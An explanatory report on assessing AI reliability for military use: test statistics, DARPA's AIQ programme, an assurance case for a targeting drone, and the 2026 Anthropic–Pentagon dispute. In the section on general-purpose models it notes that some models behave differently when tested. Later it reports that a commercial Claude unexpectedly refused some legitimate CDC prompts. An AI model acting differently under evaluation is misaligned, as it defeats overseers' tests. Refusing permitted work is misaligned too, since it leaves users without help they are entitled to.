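DARPA also hopes to replace some of this testing with mathematics through a programme called Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ). DARPA (2024) hypothesises that mathematical foundations, together with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee what an AI system is able to do, when it will do it and why. It criticises current evaluations for giving AI systems quizzes like those for people, since a system may answer differently if someone rewords the question.

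A standard result from statistics gives an idea of what a guarantee looks like and why it is hard to extend to war. Suppose testers show the classifier 10,000 independently chosen trucks and it mistakes 2% of them for armoured vehicles. With 95% confidence, its true error rate on trucks from the same source exceeds the measured rate by no more than:

√(ln(1 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 0.012

The guaranteed rate is therefore about 3.2%, and nobody had to understand the weights to calculate it. But if 5% of the trucks in the field are unlike any in the test, the formula says nothing about those. In the worst case, the classifier gets all of them wrong:

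(0.95 × 3.2%) + (0.05 × 100%) ≈ 8%

To extend the guarantee to the battlefield, someone would have to limit either the share of unfamiliar trucks or the classifier's error rate on them. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* requires its theory teams to work on the second problem, generalisation. The teams must derive mathematical results about what affects generalisation, confirm those results by experiment and write software that demonstrates them.

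Some of the programme's many teams are building test tools. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* describes software that generates new text and image tests, including deliberately difficult ones outside the range of inputs a model usually handles. DARPA's public description still presents the guarantees as a hypothesis to test and lists no results, so a weapons assessor cannot plan on having them. Because the programme concerns generative AI, it is more relevant to planning tools than to the drone's classifier.

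### An assurance case for the drone

An assurance case is a structured argument that uses evidence to support a series of smaller claims, which together support the main claim. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends assurance cases. They let a reviewer challenge each step separately, whereas a long test report may leave readers to work out the argument.

The main claim in this example is that, at the river crossing in summer, the drone will mark fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian trucks for attack.

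| Step in the argument | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The drone carries the version that testers tried | A digital fingerprint of the weights, checked before launch | Someone could skip the check |
| The drone attacks only within its measurable limits | Code review, and flights with satellite navigation jammed | Stronger jamming than in the tests |
| The classifier meets the claim for trucks like those in the test | 2,995 independent approaches without a failure | A 5% chance that a bad classifier would pass |
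| The trucks at the crossing are like those in the test | Last month's drone footage, and six weeks of work by the mock enemy | Traffic or enemy tactics may change |
| The drone usually holds fire at unfamiliar trucks | The alarm caught 90% of types left out of training | New types may be harder to catch |

The fourth step is the weakest, because it uses evidence about the past to support a claim about what an enemy and thousands of drivers will do next. The fifth step is there to limit the damage if the fourth is wrong. Suppose 2% of trucks are unfamiliar, the alarm misses 10% of those, and the classifier marks 20% of the ones it misses:

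0.02 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0004

Unfamiliar trucks alone would then cause 0.4 false engagements per 1,000 trucks. To keep the total below 1 in 1,000, testers would have to show a lower error rate for familiar trucks, which would take about 4,900 failure-free approaches instead of 2,995. If the share of unfamiliar trucks rose to 10%, they would cause 2 false engagements per 1,000 trucks, and no number of approaches to familiar trucks could support the claim. The army would do better to spend its money on watching the traffic at the crossing and improving the alarm.

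An assurance case can also mislead because the people who write one usually want the weapon to pass, and they may collect evidence for each step without looking hard for evidence against it. An independent assessor could write the opposing case. The argument also needs an expiry date. A list of critical AI challenges on GovSignals, linked to a DARPA report, includes justifying continued trust in a system for a particular mission as conditions change. For the crossing, the army could require someone to compare the traffic with the test trucks every week and suspend the approval if too many vehicles look unfamiliar.

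### Models without a list of tasks

The drone's classifier can only give a vehicle a score. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a planning tool, can propose a route, write code, summarise a report or operate other software. Testers can list the tasks they want the model to do, but there is no natural list of everything it can do. If testers fail to get it to do something, a user with a better prompt or an extra tool may still succeed. Some models also behave differently when they are being tested.

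The most practical solution is to assess a particular use instead of the whole model. If a planning tool may only choose among routes that staff have already listed, testers can measure how often it chooses a bad one, and ordinary code can reject any answer not on the list. This restriction removes much of the appeal of a general-purpose model, which is that an officer can ask it for something nobody planned. An army could still allow open-ended requests for summarising reports but not for choosing targets.

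Congress has required the Pentagon to create a framework for assessing models. Basumallik and colleagues report that the framework, due in June 2027, must set levels of assessment according to the risk of the "ultimate use case", which the law doesn't define. Developers release new models many times a year, and in June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 120 days to revise its procurement processes so that it could adopt the most advanced models quickly. The Pentagon may therefore adopt several generations of models before it has a standard way to assess them.

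Each new generation of a model needs its own assessment. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) explains that Anthropic cannot update its Claude models like conventional software and has to train a new model to replace the old one. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model, without Anthropic's supervision, before approving it for operations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and other models. This is a reasonable way to test the tasks they have thought of, but it may miss capabilities that matter in other tasks.

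A model can also fail by refusing a task. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that a commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. The court found no sign of malice or negligence, and Anthropic worked with the agency to correct the problem. An unexpected refusal during an air defence battle would be much more serious, so testers need to count refusals as well as wrong answers.

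### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over whether a supplier may forbid a military use because it considers its model too unreliable. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

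Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He called partially autonomous weapons vital and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. According to the court, he had told officials in January that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models behave and fail.

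A developer is well placed to know its model's weaknesses, and Anthropic was risking a valuable customer. But Amodei's statement contains no error rates or test results, so outsiders cannot tell how far the models fell short, or for which weapons. "Fully autonomous weapons" can mean anything from an interceptor that attacks drones over the sea to a weapon that hunts people in a city, and the same model might be good enough for the first but dangerous in the second.

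ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon still insisted on access for all lawful purposes. Its main concern was a different kind of reliability: whether Claude would be available and do what commanders ordered. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a military operation, and that the model's performance could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. He also said that Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time for exceptions to its restrictions.

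Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier which keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system creates operational uncertainty. This concern is reasonable in principle, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a company to approve a new use, and a weapon that might stop working is unreliable however accurate it is. In February, Defense Secretary Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that no supplier would have a veto. In March he designated the company a supply chain risk, which excluded its products from national security systems.

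Two courts then ruled differently under different laws. On 27 August the district court in California set aside one designation. It found undisputed evidence that a deployed Claude model does not change by itself and that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. The Pentagon did not explain in its record why its own tests would fail to detect drift or hidden biases, and its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

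On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that when Anthropic said it has no remote "kill switch", the majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor that openly restricts how customers use its product.

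Both courts raised a valid concern about model versions. The Pentagon can test a fixed model, but it will want newer ones, and each could behave differently because of choices Anthropic made in training. Testing every new version would address much of that risk, though tests might miss a change that appears only in unusual situations. The same is true of models from any other supplier.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In late November, Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request. The case concerns what the Pentagon may lawfully do to a supplier, so the ruling will not show whether Claude can select targets reliably. Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos,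 less than six weeks after Amodei's statement, so even a sound assessment of the February models would have to be followed by new tests. Those tests would have to specify the weapon, the operating envelope and the acceptable rates of false engagements, missed targets and refusals.
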